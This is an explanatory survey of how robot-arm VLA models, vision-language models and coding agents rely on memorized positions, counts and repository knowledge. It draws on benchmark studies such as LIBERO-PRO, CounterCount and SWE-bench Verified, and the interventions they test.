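A network that controls a robot arm can memorize where an object stood during training, much as a driving network can memorize the lanes of a familiar street. When the network later recognizes the table or the written request, the arm reaches for that spot, even if someone has moved the object and the cameras show its new position.

Most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which follow written instructions. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, train it on recordings of many robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks.

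The most widely used benchmark for VLAs is LIBERO, a set of simulated scenes in which one arm moves household objects on a table. Its main tasks form four suites of ten. In the Object suite, the arm puts a different product into a basket in each task. In the Spatial suite, it fetches a bowl from different places. The Goal tasks all share one scene, and the Long tasks have several steps.

### Test scenes that match the demonstrations

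Each LIBERO task comes with about 50 human demonstrations, all in the same layout. *Cairn* (Kratimenos, Daniilidis and Chatzipantazis, 2026) reports that the paths of the carried object differ by only 2 to 4 centimetres on average across these demonstrations. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard tests keep the instruction, objects and surroundings of the training task, and shift the starting positions by amounts too small to notice. Many VLAs complete more than 90 percent of these tests.

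Zhou and colleagues made larger changes to the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0's successor π0.5. Moving the objects or changing the task lowered success rates the most. With moved objects in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded 38 percent of the time. In a separate test that varied how far an object was moved, success rates fell to zero beyond 0.2 units (probably metres) for OpenVLA and π0, and at roughly 0.4 for π0.5.

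In some of the failures, the arm seemed to replay a demonstration. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm made almost the same movement as before.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change, including moved cameras, different lighting and rewritten instructions. Changing the layout of the objects lowered success rates by 15 to 61 percentage points. For several models, adding distracting objects to the table lowered success rates only a little, while moving the target object lowered them much more.

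Fei and colleagues also gave the models a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method, did about as well on the Object suite as it did with the normal instruction. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rate dropped nearly to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

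Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models had memorized sequences of actions and layouts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, tests 17 policies, all of which lost between 25 and 42 points on average under changes made before the robot started. But it warns that such failures do not by themselves establish memorization. As with the altered Atari games, the movements are better evidence than a low score, so it matters where the arm goes when it fails.

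### A lookup from the scene and a lookup from the instruction

When an arm reaches for an object's old place, the network may have memorized that place in one of two ways. In most LIBERO suites, either the scene or the instruction alone is enough to identify the task. The network could therefore have learned to associate the scene with where the arm went, or the words "alphabet soup" with where the soup stood. If someone moves the soup and then asks for it, either association sends the arm to the soup's old place.

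Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, kept the scene the same and changed the request to test whether a network had memorized an object's position or was reading it from the image. Suppose that in training the soup is always at place A when the task is to fetch soup, and the butter is always at place B when the task is to fetch butter. The soup scene also contains butter, but at a third place. If the experimenter then asks for butter in the soup scene, a network that memorized a position for each scene reaches to A, and one that memorized a position for each instruction reaches to B. Only a network that reads the butter's position from the image reaches for the butter.

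They tested six VLAs on five such combinations of scene and request, and recorded where the gripper first closed. They also ran the simpler test, in which the requested object swaps places with another and the instruction stays the same. The table gives percentages of 100 or 200 runs per model. The first three columns of figures are for the changed request, and the last is for the swapped object.

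| Model | Went to the place used in this scene | Went to the requested object's old place | Went to the requested object | Went to the swapped object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 83.5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 | 21 |

Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly show the scene shortcut, which fits OpenVLA-OFT's success with a blank instruction. The three π models mostly show the instruction shortcut. They respond to language, but a new request sends the arm to a different remembered place. Five of the six models would have looked the same on the swap test alone.

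*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour by labelling what the arm did in 381 runs of π0.5 with altered scenes or requests. The arm repeated the scene's original task in 52 percent of the runs and carried out another task from the demonstrations in 15 percent. It did what the new situation required, or nearly so, in 27 percent. Only 4 percent of the runs had no recognizable plan. Networks that were simply confused by unfamiliar images would presumably have produced more such runs.

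When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 centimetres, however, the arm followed it, so it was not replaying fixed coordinates. In nine runs they swapped two objects and also shifted the one now in the target's old place. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shifted object, though it was the wrong one. The lookup seems to determine the general destination, and vision then guides the gripper to whatever is there. This would explain why the models cope with small displacements and fail with large ones.

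### Attention that follows the moved object

Of the six models, only π0.5 ever reached the swapped object, so Zhang and colleagues examined whether it could locate the object in the image. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which here include pieces of words and small squares of the camera image. Attention lets each token take in information from other tokens, using weights that the network computes for each input. The weights from an object's name to the image squares are a clue to where the network locates that object.

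In π0.5, attention from an object's name followed the object when it moved. When a wine bottle moved, the share of attention from its name to its new position rose from 0 to 30 percent. Across nine moved objects, attention from the name to the object was 6.4 times the average for the image, compared with 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, π0-FAST and π0, attention from the object's own name was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

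The difference arose before any of the models trained on LIBERO. All three π models started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose attention also follows a moved object. The versions of π0 and π0-FAST trained only on general robot data had already lost this ability, while the equivalent version of π0.5 kept it.

*Visual grounding* is the ability to locate in an image the object that the words name. π0.5 appears to have this ability, yet its arm usually goes to where the object used to be. Attention alone can't explain this. Either π0.5 does not use the object's current position, or it does and something else outweighs it.

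### Blocking one path at a time

The instruction can affect π0.5's movements through two paths. The action tokens, which become the movement, attend to the instruction directly. They also attend to the image tokens, which carry information from the instruction because they attend to it too. Zhang and colleagues blocked each path in turn by setting the corresponding attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the images or the instruction.

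Tests confirmed that each block removed its path completely. When the path through the image was blocked, reordering the words of the instruction did not change the image tokens. When the direct path was blocked, replacing the network's internal values for the instruction did not change the planned movement.

The main experiment used five tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another, with 200 runs for each condition. In two of the tasks, the object's new position was one that other tasks had used for their targets in training, so the arm could have reached it by looking up a memorized position. Zhang and colleagues did not count those runs as correct reaches, which left the unmodified network with 29 correct reaches.

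| Path blocked | Correct reaches | Went to the old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The last column includes all five tasks, so it can exceed the number of correct reaches. The arm can also complete a task after first closing its gripper somewhere else.

Blocking the path through the image removed every correct reach, so π0.5 does use the object's position in the image. Blocking the direct path more than doubled the correct reaches and halved the trips to the old place. The same instruction therefore steers the arm towards the object through the image and towards the old place through the direct path. Like the mouse that sometimes chose the cheese and sometimes the corner, π0.5 uses both perception and memory, but when they conflict it usually reaches for the old place.

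In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs when the direct path was blocked. In a repeat with 250 runs, it reached the object 249 times with the direct path blocked and 213 times with the path through the image blocked. Either path is usually enough when the object is in its usual place, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the conflict.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what the direct path carries by giving the action tokens the instruction for one object while the image tokens received a different instruction or none. In the orange juice task, when the direct path carried an instruction for a second object and the image tokens received none, the arm went to the second object's old place in all 50 runs. It went there in 30 of 50 runs when the direct path carried no instruction either. When the image tokens received the orange juice instruction, the arm went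 there in 16 of 50 runs with the second object's instruction on the direct path, and never without it. So the direct path carries something like a stored location for each instruction.

The separation is imperfect because the instruction tokens already contain information from the image when the action tokens attend to them, and the image tokens may also contain some of the stored location. With both paths blocked, the instruction can't affect the movement, yet the arm still went to the old place in 86 of 200 runs. In those runs, the scene alone may have triggered a lookup, or the arm may have gone to a common destination from training.

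π0, the other model that Zhang and colleagues examined this way, has no such hidden ability. When they blocked its direct path, the arm went to the object's old position in 198 of 200 runs and never reached the moved object. Both models make the same mistake in most runs, but only π0.5 has information about the object's current position that it could use to correct the mistake.

### Correcting the movement at run time

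If one path helps and the other misleads, it should be possible to strengthen the first and weaken the second without retraining. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method they call Pathway-Separated Guidance. Like the VLA trained on paired camera views, π0.5 turns random numbers into a short movement step by step. Let v be the direction of adjustment at one of its ten steps. The method computes this direction twice more, once while the image tokens can't take in the names of objects and once while the action tokens can't attend to the instruction. Subtracting each result from v gives the contribution of the path that was missing:

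g = v − v(without object names in the image tokens)

d = v − v(without the direct path)

The arm then follows a corrected direction:

v′ = v + a·g − b·d

Setting a = 0 and b = 0 gives the original network. Zhang and colleagues chose b = 1, which removes the direct path's contribution, and a = 5, which adds the image path's contribution five more times. The correction applies to the arm's motion but not to the gripper's opening and closing. It requires no information about where the object is, and it makes each round of planning take about one and a half times as long.

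On the Object suite with swapped objects, the share of runs in which π0.5 reached the right object rose from 22.0 to 52.6 percent, and the success rate rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. On the original LIBERO tasks, the success rate fell from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. Some of the starting positions used to choose a and b also appeared in the test. But in runs that shared neither a task nor a starting position with that selection, the share that reached the right object still rose from 18.2 to 42.5 percent.

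Both parts of the correction help. In a smaller test of 200 runs, the unmodified network reached the object 42 times. Strengthening only the image path raised this to 89, removing only the direct path raised it to 75, and doing both raised it to 105.

An earlier method called CAG strengthens the instruction as a whole. It compares v with the direction the network gives when it has no instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

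v′ = v + w·(v − v(without the instruction))

This difference includes both the useful and the misleading effects of language. When the target was the alphabet soup, CAG reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the wrong reaches ended at the butter, which stood where the soup used to be. Increasing the influence of language on a network can therefore strengthen a memorized response that the language triggers.

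Pathway-Separated Guidance can amplify only what the network already detects. It raised correct reaches for the milk from 0 to 46 out of 50 but did not improve reaches for the barbecue sauce, whose name did not draw the network's attention to the right bottle. It produced 6 correct reaches in 500 runs when applied to π0.

How far the target had moved also mattered. In a set of Goal scenes where the old place was empty, π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 centimetres, even without the correction. The correction raised its reaching from 55 to 100 percent for targets that had moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and from 24 to 50 percent for those that had moved further. When Zhang and colleagues replaced g with a push in the true direction of the object, reaching at the greatest distances rose to 81 percent. The arm still completed the task in only 18 percent of runs, so going to the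 right place was not its only difficulty.

### Steering the object after the grasp

An arm can also carry an object to the place where its destination used to be. *Cairn* addresses this second half of the task by leaving π0.5 unchanged and adding a small network that plans a route for the object in the gripper. This planner takes the instruction and a three-dimensional scan of the scene and the object, and proposes 16 routes from grasp to release. The system discards routes that pass too close to an obstacle and picks a typical one from the rest. Each time π0.5 plans a movement, the system predicts where it would take the object and alters it just enough to close about 70 percent of the gap between that position and the next point on the route.

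Kratimenos and colleagues tested the system on 1,941 new scenes with moved objects, about half of which also had obstacles. Success rose from 24.5 to 95.1 percent. When π0.5 failed on its own, it typically ended up 45 centimetres from the right container. But every run started with the object already in the gripper, which is unusual and may explain some of π0.5's difficulty.

Fine-tuning π0.5 on similar new layouts worked almost as well, with 91.3 percent success, but it lowered success on the standard LIBERO tasks from 96.5 to 70.5 percent. With *Cairn*, success on the standard tasks was 97.0 percent.

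The planner would also have memorized destinations if the containers had stayed in place in its training data. Kratimenos and colleagues trained it on generated demonstrations in which the containers moved, and its chosen route ended at the right container in 97.3 percent of runs. When they trained the same network only on LIBERO's own demonstrations, the figure was 16.3 percent.

In LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects, *Cairn* raised success only from 27.3 to 38.0 percent. These runs start before the grasp, and *Cairn* can't help if π0.5 picks up the wrong object or nothing. It doesn't apply to 13 of the 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer. On the other 27, success rose from 54.4 to 81.1 percent when π0.5 had picked up the right object.

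### Moved objects on physical robots

Some physical robots cope much better with moved objects than these simulations suggest. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) tested four policies on a two-armed robot. The table gives success rates in percent, first with objects in familiar places and then with the same objects in random positions and orientations.

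| Task | π0 | ACT | OpenVLA-OFT | RDT-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a dish | 87 to 85 | 86 to 36 | 29 to 15 | 27 to 14 |
| Put a sponge in a pot | 83 to 80 | 85 to 32 | 23 to 11 | 24 to 12 |
| Unzip a bag | 67 to 56 | 22 to 3 | 0 to 0 | 3 to 1 |
| Fold shorts | 52 to 46 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |

π0 lost only two points when cleaning a dish, while ACT, which had been just as good with familiar positions, lost 50. The paper gives 50 trials per setting, although 87 and 85 percent are not possible results of exactly 50 trials. With about that many, chance could hide a loss of some 15 points for π0, but it could not account for ACT's.

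In LIBERO, π0 went to the object's old position in 197 of 200 runs with swapped objects. The difference most likely comes from the demonstrations used for fine-tuning. LIBERO's demonstrations barely vary the layout, whereas Zhang, Qi and Zheng recorded theirs with many starting positions and orientations, so a single memorized position would often have been wrong during training.

OpenVLA-OFT's behaviour supports this explanation. After training on LIBERO, it never reached the swapped object. On the physical robot, its gripper moved to roughly the right place about 80 percent of the time and then often missed the object by less than a centimetre. Its low scores there come mostly from imprecise grasping, but they would be easy to mistake for evidence that it had memorized positions.

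Varied demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, because ACT learned from the same ones as π0 and still failed. ACT started from scratch on each task, while π0 had already trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. That earlier training may have helped it use the variation better, though it did not protect π0 from LIBERO's fixed layouts. ACT also receives no instruction, so its failures can't come from a lookup triggered by words.

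The tests may also have differed in difficulty. Zhang, Qi and Zheng do not report how far the objects were moved from their positions in the demonstrations. If the demonstrated positions covered most of the workbench, many of the random positions would have been close to a familiar one. In the LIBERO Goal scenes where the target's old place was left empty, π0 reached 42.5 percent of the targets that had been moved less than 20 centimetres and none that had been moved further. A swap is harder still, because it puts another object at the old place, where the gripper can close on it.

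Other physical robots have done badly, so the contrast isn't simply between simulation and reality. In *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026), OpenVLA put an object in a box in 19 of 30 trials under the training conditions, but in 7 of 30 when the object started in a different position. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), two other VLAs succeeded in 20 and 35 percent of trials when a piece of broccoli was placed in new positions. A fine-tuning method meant to preserve more of what the models had already learned raised these rates to 40 and 50 percent.

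Chen and colleagues tested the role of the demonstrations more directly. They trained the network on pairs of scenes that have the same instruction but require different movements, so it could not learn where to go from the instruction alone. On a physical arm, success at new positions rose from 3 to 35 of 40 trials, with 400 demonstrations in both cases. The method also puts both scenes of a pair into the same training update, but in simulation the varied data accounted for most of the improvement on swapped objects.

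The network also has to tell the scenes apart. In an early version for LIBERO's Object suite, Chen and colleagues mirrored each scene from front to back. This changed the correct movement but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image. Success on the original, unmirrored tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent, because the instruction no longer determined the movement and the network couldn't reliably tell from the image which movement was right. Mirroring the scenes from left to right, or also shifting them, restored the network's performance.

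## Vision-language models that count from memory

A vision-language model can answer the question "How many legs does this dog have?" by counting the legs in the image, or by recognizing a dog and recalling that dogs nearly always have four. The second method is like a robot arm recalling where an object used to be instead of looking for it. Both methods give the right answer on an ordinary photograph. To find out which one a model uses, researchers alter images of familiar things, for instance by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe, and ask the model for a count.

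In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of spring 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on original and altered images. All five answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. When counting the legs of 91 kinds of animal with an added leg, their average accuracy was 2.12 percent. Their average accuracy was 17.05 percent on the full benchmark, VLMBias, which also includes logos, flags, chessboards and optical illusions. On that benchmark, 75.7 percent of the answers matched what the researchers had expected from a model that ignored the change.

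Some of these questions are hard even without a misleading memory, because a logo on a car can be tiny and a flag can have dozens of stars. People working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 percent. A model's wrong answer could therefore come from weak counting rather than memory.

### Pairs of images with one part changed

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made the counting easier in *CounterCount*, a benchmark of 554 pairs of images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Most of the counts are small. An image generator made each ordinary picture and then edited it, and the researchers checked every pair by hand. Each question offers four answers: the true count, the usual count and two other numbers.

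Twenty-five people looked at each image for at most 25 seconds, and their majority answer was right for 98.9 percent of the ordinary images and 97.5 percent of the altered ones. In results from about September 2026, sixteen models averaged 91.6 percent on the ordinary images and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9 percent, but scored only 47.5 percent on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B had the highest score on altered images, 64.6 percent. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, though in the Gemma 3 family they did worse.

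### Why the errors point to memory

On the altered images, the models gave the usual count 39.1 percent of the time and another wrong number 11.4 percent of the time, so the usual count made up 77 percent of their errors. It would have made up about 33 percent if the models had simply miscounted and chosen the three wrong options equally often. The other two wrong options averaged about 5.7 percent of answers each. If miscounting also produced the usual count in 5.7 percent of answers, memory would account for the rest of the usual-count answers, or about 33 percent of all answers.

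Miscounts are unlikely to be spread so evenly, though, because a model that overlooks one leg of a five-legged dog answers four without remembering anything about dogs. Overlooking a part can't explain the results for removed parts, since missing a leg on a three-legged cat gives two, not four. Yet the models gave the usual count for 64 to 67 percent of the images with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36 percent of those with a part added. The list of options was not responsible either, as 39.3 percent of the models' answers were still the usual count when they had to write the number themselves.

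Accuracy on altered images was 69 percent when the true count was two, but fell to 20 percent when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary images did not decline in this way. A model that counted in both cases should have had trouble with large numbers in both, so many of the correct answers about ordinary images probably came from memory too. The decline on altered images suggests that weak counting adds to the errors when there are many parts.

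The results also varied with the subject. For altered insects and other crawling creatures, the models gave the usual count 73 percent of the time and the right count 20 percent of the time. For altered buildings, they gave the usual count only 9 percent of the time and the right count 82 percent. Insects always have six legs, while a cottage can have one chimney or three, so there is less of a fixed count to memorize for buildings. But insect legs are also thin and numerous, which makes them harder to count.

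### What triggers the remembered number

Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in each question with a general word, so that "parrot" became "animal". The results barely changed, so the picture alone can trigger recall of the memorized count. Naming the subject can still strengthen this recall. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to the altered images, accuracy fell by another two to six points.

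If recognizing the subject triggers the remembered number, hiding the subject should help. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else, including the rest of the animal. Accuracy on altered images rose by only 4.3 points, but a model can still recognize a bird from a sharp leg or feather. In 2025, Vo and colleagues raised average accuracy from 17.05 to 38.14 percent by removing or replacing the backgrounds in their images.

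In October 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues reported a more targeted test in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They used a tool that assigns each image token an approximate meaning in words, then blocked the models from using tokens with meanings such as "peacock" while answering. On a mixture of ordinary and altered animals, this raised Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9 to 58.8 percent and Qwen3-VL 32B's by 14.2 points. Blocking the same number of other image tokens helped less, so the tokens that identify the animal cause some of the errors.

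Telling a model to look carefully has less effect. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images had unrealistic counts and told them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on altered images rose from 49.5 to 53.8 percent. Letting four of the models reason at length before answering raised accuracy by 3.8 points in a single run.

Asking for the location of each part may work better for some images. In *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) told open models to outline every star on an altered flag before counting. Accuracy rose to as much as 40 percent in these September 2025 tests, but the models still had trouble counting animal legs.

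### Strengthening attention to the counted parts

A model might recall the usual number of legs because it didn't detect the extra one, or it might detect the extra leg but fail to use that information. Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could get the leg count right 95.26 percent of the time from the output of the models' image encoders, which process the picture before the language model receives it. This shows that the count could usually be recovered from the encoders' output, but not that the language model could use it.

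Alzahrani and colleagues measured the attention from the answer to the counted parts. This attention was 35.2 percent higher when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and 19.6 percent higher in Gemma-3-4B. This is only a correlation. Parts that are easy to see could attract more attention and also be easier to count.

To test whether attention affects the answer, they increased it artificially. A transformer computes a score *z* for each token and turns the scores into weights:

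weight of token *j* = exp(*z*ⱼ) / sum of exp(*z*ₖ) over all tokens *k*

Adding log *α* to a token's score *z* multiplies exp(*z*) by *α*. If the tokens covering a dog's legs have 10 percent of the attention and *α* is 3, their new share is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 percent. The model still receives the same image and question tokens. Each attention head computes its own set of weights, and the researchers applied this change in the 5 to 10 percent of heads that already focused most on the counted parts.

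Accuracy on altered images rose in all 14 open models, by 3.3 points on average. The models therefore had some information about the counted parts that they had not been using. The same was true of the robot model whose attention followed a moved object that its arm did not reach. Seven of the models gained 2.8 points on average with a best setting that only amplified attention. In the other seven, the best setting also blocked the rest of the image in the chosen heads, which might have helped by hiding the animal.

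These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model. The method also needs someone to mark where the counted parts are. Even with this help, most of the gap between ordinary and altered images remained. Either the image tokens often lack the necessary detail, or more attention isn't enough to make the model count.

### Examples in the prompt

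Wang and colleagues had more success with worked examples. Before the question, they showed the model other images with the same kind of question and the correct answer, such as a five-legged dog labelled "5". They mixed ordinary and altered images where possible, and balanced the answers so that the model couldn't do well by repeating the most common one. The table gives the change in leg-counting accuracy, in percentage points, when Qwen3-VL models received 16 examples.

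| Model size, in billions of parameters | Altered animals | Ordinary animals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +11.0 | −5.7 |
| 8 | +8.6 | 0 |
| 32 | +32.6 | −7.0 |
| 235 | +29.4 | −6.3 |

In the two larger models, most of the improvement probably came from counting. If the examples had only taught the models to avoid the usual number, accuracy on ordinary animals should have fallen sharply, because the usual number is correct there. These two models lost far less accuracy on ordinary animals than they gained on altered ones. In the 32-billion-parameter model, attention also shifted from tokens that suggested the usual answer, such as those identifying the animal, to tokens that supported the correct one, such as those showing its legs.

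Examples did not improve the models' underlying ability to count. The gains were smaller for altered animals with four or five legs. Wang and colleagues also tested images of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number for a model to recall. The examples did not consistently help with these images and made some counts less accurate.

Other attempts to use examples have failed. Vo and colleagues showed their 2025 models pictures of altered animals with the correct counts, but this did not help, and some models questioned whether the examples were valid. In *BaseRSI* (November 2026), Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that four examples lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score on 128 VLMBias questions from 74.7 to 68.0 percent. These studies differ in the number of examples, their content and the models, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

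### Memory or resolution

On the same 128 questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 62.8 percent and GPT-6 Luna 50.8 percent in November 2026. The best model in the 2025 study scored 20.25 percent, but that was on the whole benchmark, so the improvement can't be measured exactly. Neither newer model is its developer's most capable.

Newer models can still give an animal's usual number of legs instead of the number in the picture. Zhang and colleagues showed a picture of a three-legged bird to four closed models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, and they answered two in all 21 runs. Qwen3.8-27B also answered two in nine of ten runs, but only 16 of its image tokens covered the bird's legs. When the researchers enlarged the picture, the same model answered three in all five runs, which suggests that it had been unable to see the third leg clearly.

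Zhang and colleagues also modified Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. The first split each picture into more tokens to give the model a finer view, which raised the number of tokens on the bird's legs from 16 to 280. The second altered the model's weights to imitate the effect of telling it to count what is visible and not to substitute the typical number. The table shows how often each version was right about four altered images.

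| Image | Original model | Enlarged image | Finer view | Counting procedure | Finer view and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird with three legs | 1 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Wolf with five legs | 0 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Adidas shoe with four stripes | 2 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Audi logo with five rings | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 |

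Resolution was the main problem for the two animals, but not for the Audi logo. With four times as many tokens on the logo, the model still answered four. In its written reasoning, it named the brand and then counted to four.

The researchers picked these images because the original model usually failed on them and the modified one succeeded, so they don't show how common each problem is. Across all 128 questions, the finer view alone raised accuracy from 74.7 to 78.4 percent, the counting procedure alone raised it to 81.0 percent, and the two together raised it to 91.1 percent. The combined gain of 16.4 points is larger than the two separate gains added together (10.0 points), which is consistent with some questions requiring both a clear view and a decision to count. However, the counting procedure came from practice questions in the same benchmark, so the model may partly have learned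 to expect altered images.

Low resolution and memory can easily contribute to the same error. If a model can't make out how many legs a bird has, two is the best guess, and training on ordinary birds rewards that guess. Low resolution would then explain why the model misses the third leg, and memory would explain why it answers two.

In 2025, Vo and colleagues tested versions of their images between 384 and 1,152 pixels across and found that size made little difference. Their models may have relied too heavily on memory for larger images to help, or may not have turned the extra pixels into usable detail. The *CounterCount* images are 480 pixels wide and high. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, each token of Qwen3.8-27B covers a square about 30 pixels across, so a whole *CounterCount* image would get only about 250 tokens at that scale. Some of the errors on that benchmark may therefore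 come from low resolution, and testing the same models on enlarged copies of its images would show how many.

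## Coding agents that know the repository in advance

A *coding agent* is a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next. To fix a bug in a large program, it can search the files for the faulty code or recall from training where that code is.

The best-known test of coding agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from twelve popular Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. The agent receives a bug report and the project's *repository* (the folder that holds its code) as it was before the developers fixed the bug. The agent changes the code without ever seeing the tests, and it succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the other tests still pass. A programmer new to the project would have to explore the repository to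 find the bug.

The projects are public, however, so a model may have trained on them. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) searched a widely used collection of training code for the repositories in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. They found 83 to 92 percent of them, depending on the version of the collection. A model trained on this code could learn the names of a project's files and functions, and even the fix for a particular bug, since the corrected code is public too. Ramos and colleagues note that a model may write better repairs for a familiar project even if it has never seen the fix.

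### Recalling the fault from the bug report

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether models could name the file containing a fault when given only the project's name and a bug report. With reports that mentioned file paths or import statements excluded, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 70 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, 63 percent of other SWE-bench tasks, 50 percent of newer tasks from the same projects, and 47 percent of tasks from other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas.

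The 47 percent shows how far a model can get with sensible guesses and general knowledge of a well-known project. The difference between 50 and 70 percent within the same projects suggests that o3 also recalled specific bugs. Liang and colleagues conclude that models know the SWE-bench projects better than other popular ones, but the evidence for this is weaker, because four of the ten models did slightly better on the other projects than on the newer SWE-bench ones.

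Models can also recall the fix itself. When Liang and colleagues showed models the lines just before each change, the models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7 to 31.6 percent of the tasks. OpenAI found that, given only the task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash could produce the corrected code for one task, with its line numbers.

Memory can even supply facts that the repository doesn't contain. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the bug report does not ask for and that did not yet exist in the code the agent received. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name around that time.

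In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for recall across the whole benchmark. Human experts divided each bug report into pieces, from general to specific. The model began with the task's identifier and a few pieces, and the experts revealed more in each round. The model could not see the repository, the fix or the tests. The experts counted an answer as recall if it contained task-specific details that had not yet appeared in the prompt.

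Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65 percent of the tasks, and recalled part of the actual fix or the tests on more than 18 percent. The first figure includes tasks where the model named only an affected file or function, which it might have inferred from the report and general knowledge of the project. It is less likely to have inferred part of the fix or the tests.

### Renaming the repository

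A model that can recall a fix when asked may still find the fault by searching when it has the code in front of it. To see whether agents relied on memory, Chen and colleagues altered the tasks so that they no longer looked like what a model might remember, but kept the programs' behaviour the same. They made four changes:

- They reworded the bug report.
- They renamed the project's files, folders, classes and functions. Django's class QuerySet, which represents a database query, could become LedgerSuite. Other names containing "Query" would then contain "Ledger" instead. Names belonging to Python itself or to outside libraries stayed the same.
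- They reordered the functions and classes within files wherever the order made no difference.
- They rewrote the code around the fault so that it did the same thing in a different way, including the bug.

The renaming used a translation program between the agent and the repository. The program replaced the old names with new ones in everything the agent read and changed them back in the agent's commands. The reordering and rewriting altered the actual code, but only in files that the real fix changes. The researchers kept an altered version only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed.

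The table gives the percentage of the 500 tasks that three models solved, using the same simple agent software.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Report reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Names changed | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
| Code rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

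With all four changes, success fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Renaming caused the largest drop in every model they tested with one change at a time, and it accounted for all of DeepSeek-v4-Flash's loss.

The agents also took more actions per task. GPT-5.4-mini went from 11 to 20, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 46 to 100. Of the extra actions, 82 and 84 percent respectively were exploration, meaning moving around the repository, searching it, reading files and running small pieces of code to see what they do. Only a small part were editing and testing. One would expect this split from agents that no longer knew where to look, but an agent that always spends most of its time exploring would show a similar split if the whole task took longer.

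In one task, the agent had to stop Django from overwriting a method that users had written themselves. In the original repository, it searched the right folder almost at once, found the faulty code and finished in 37 actions. In the altered repository, it listed folders, searched both the code and the tests, and read configuration files. It took 217 actions to submit the same fix.

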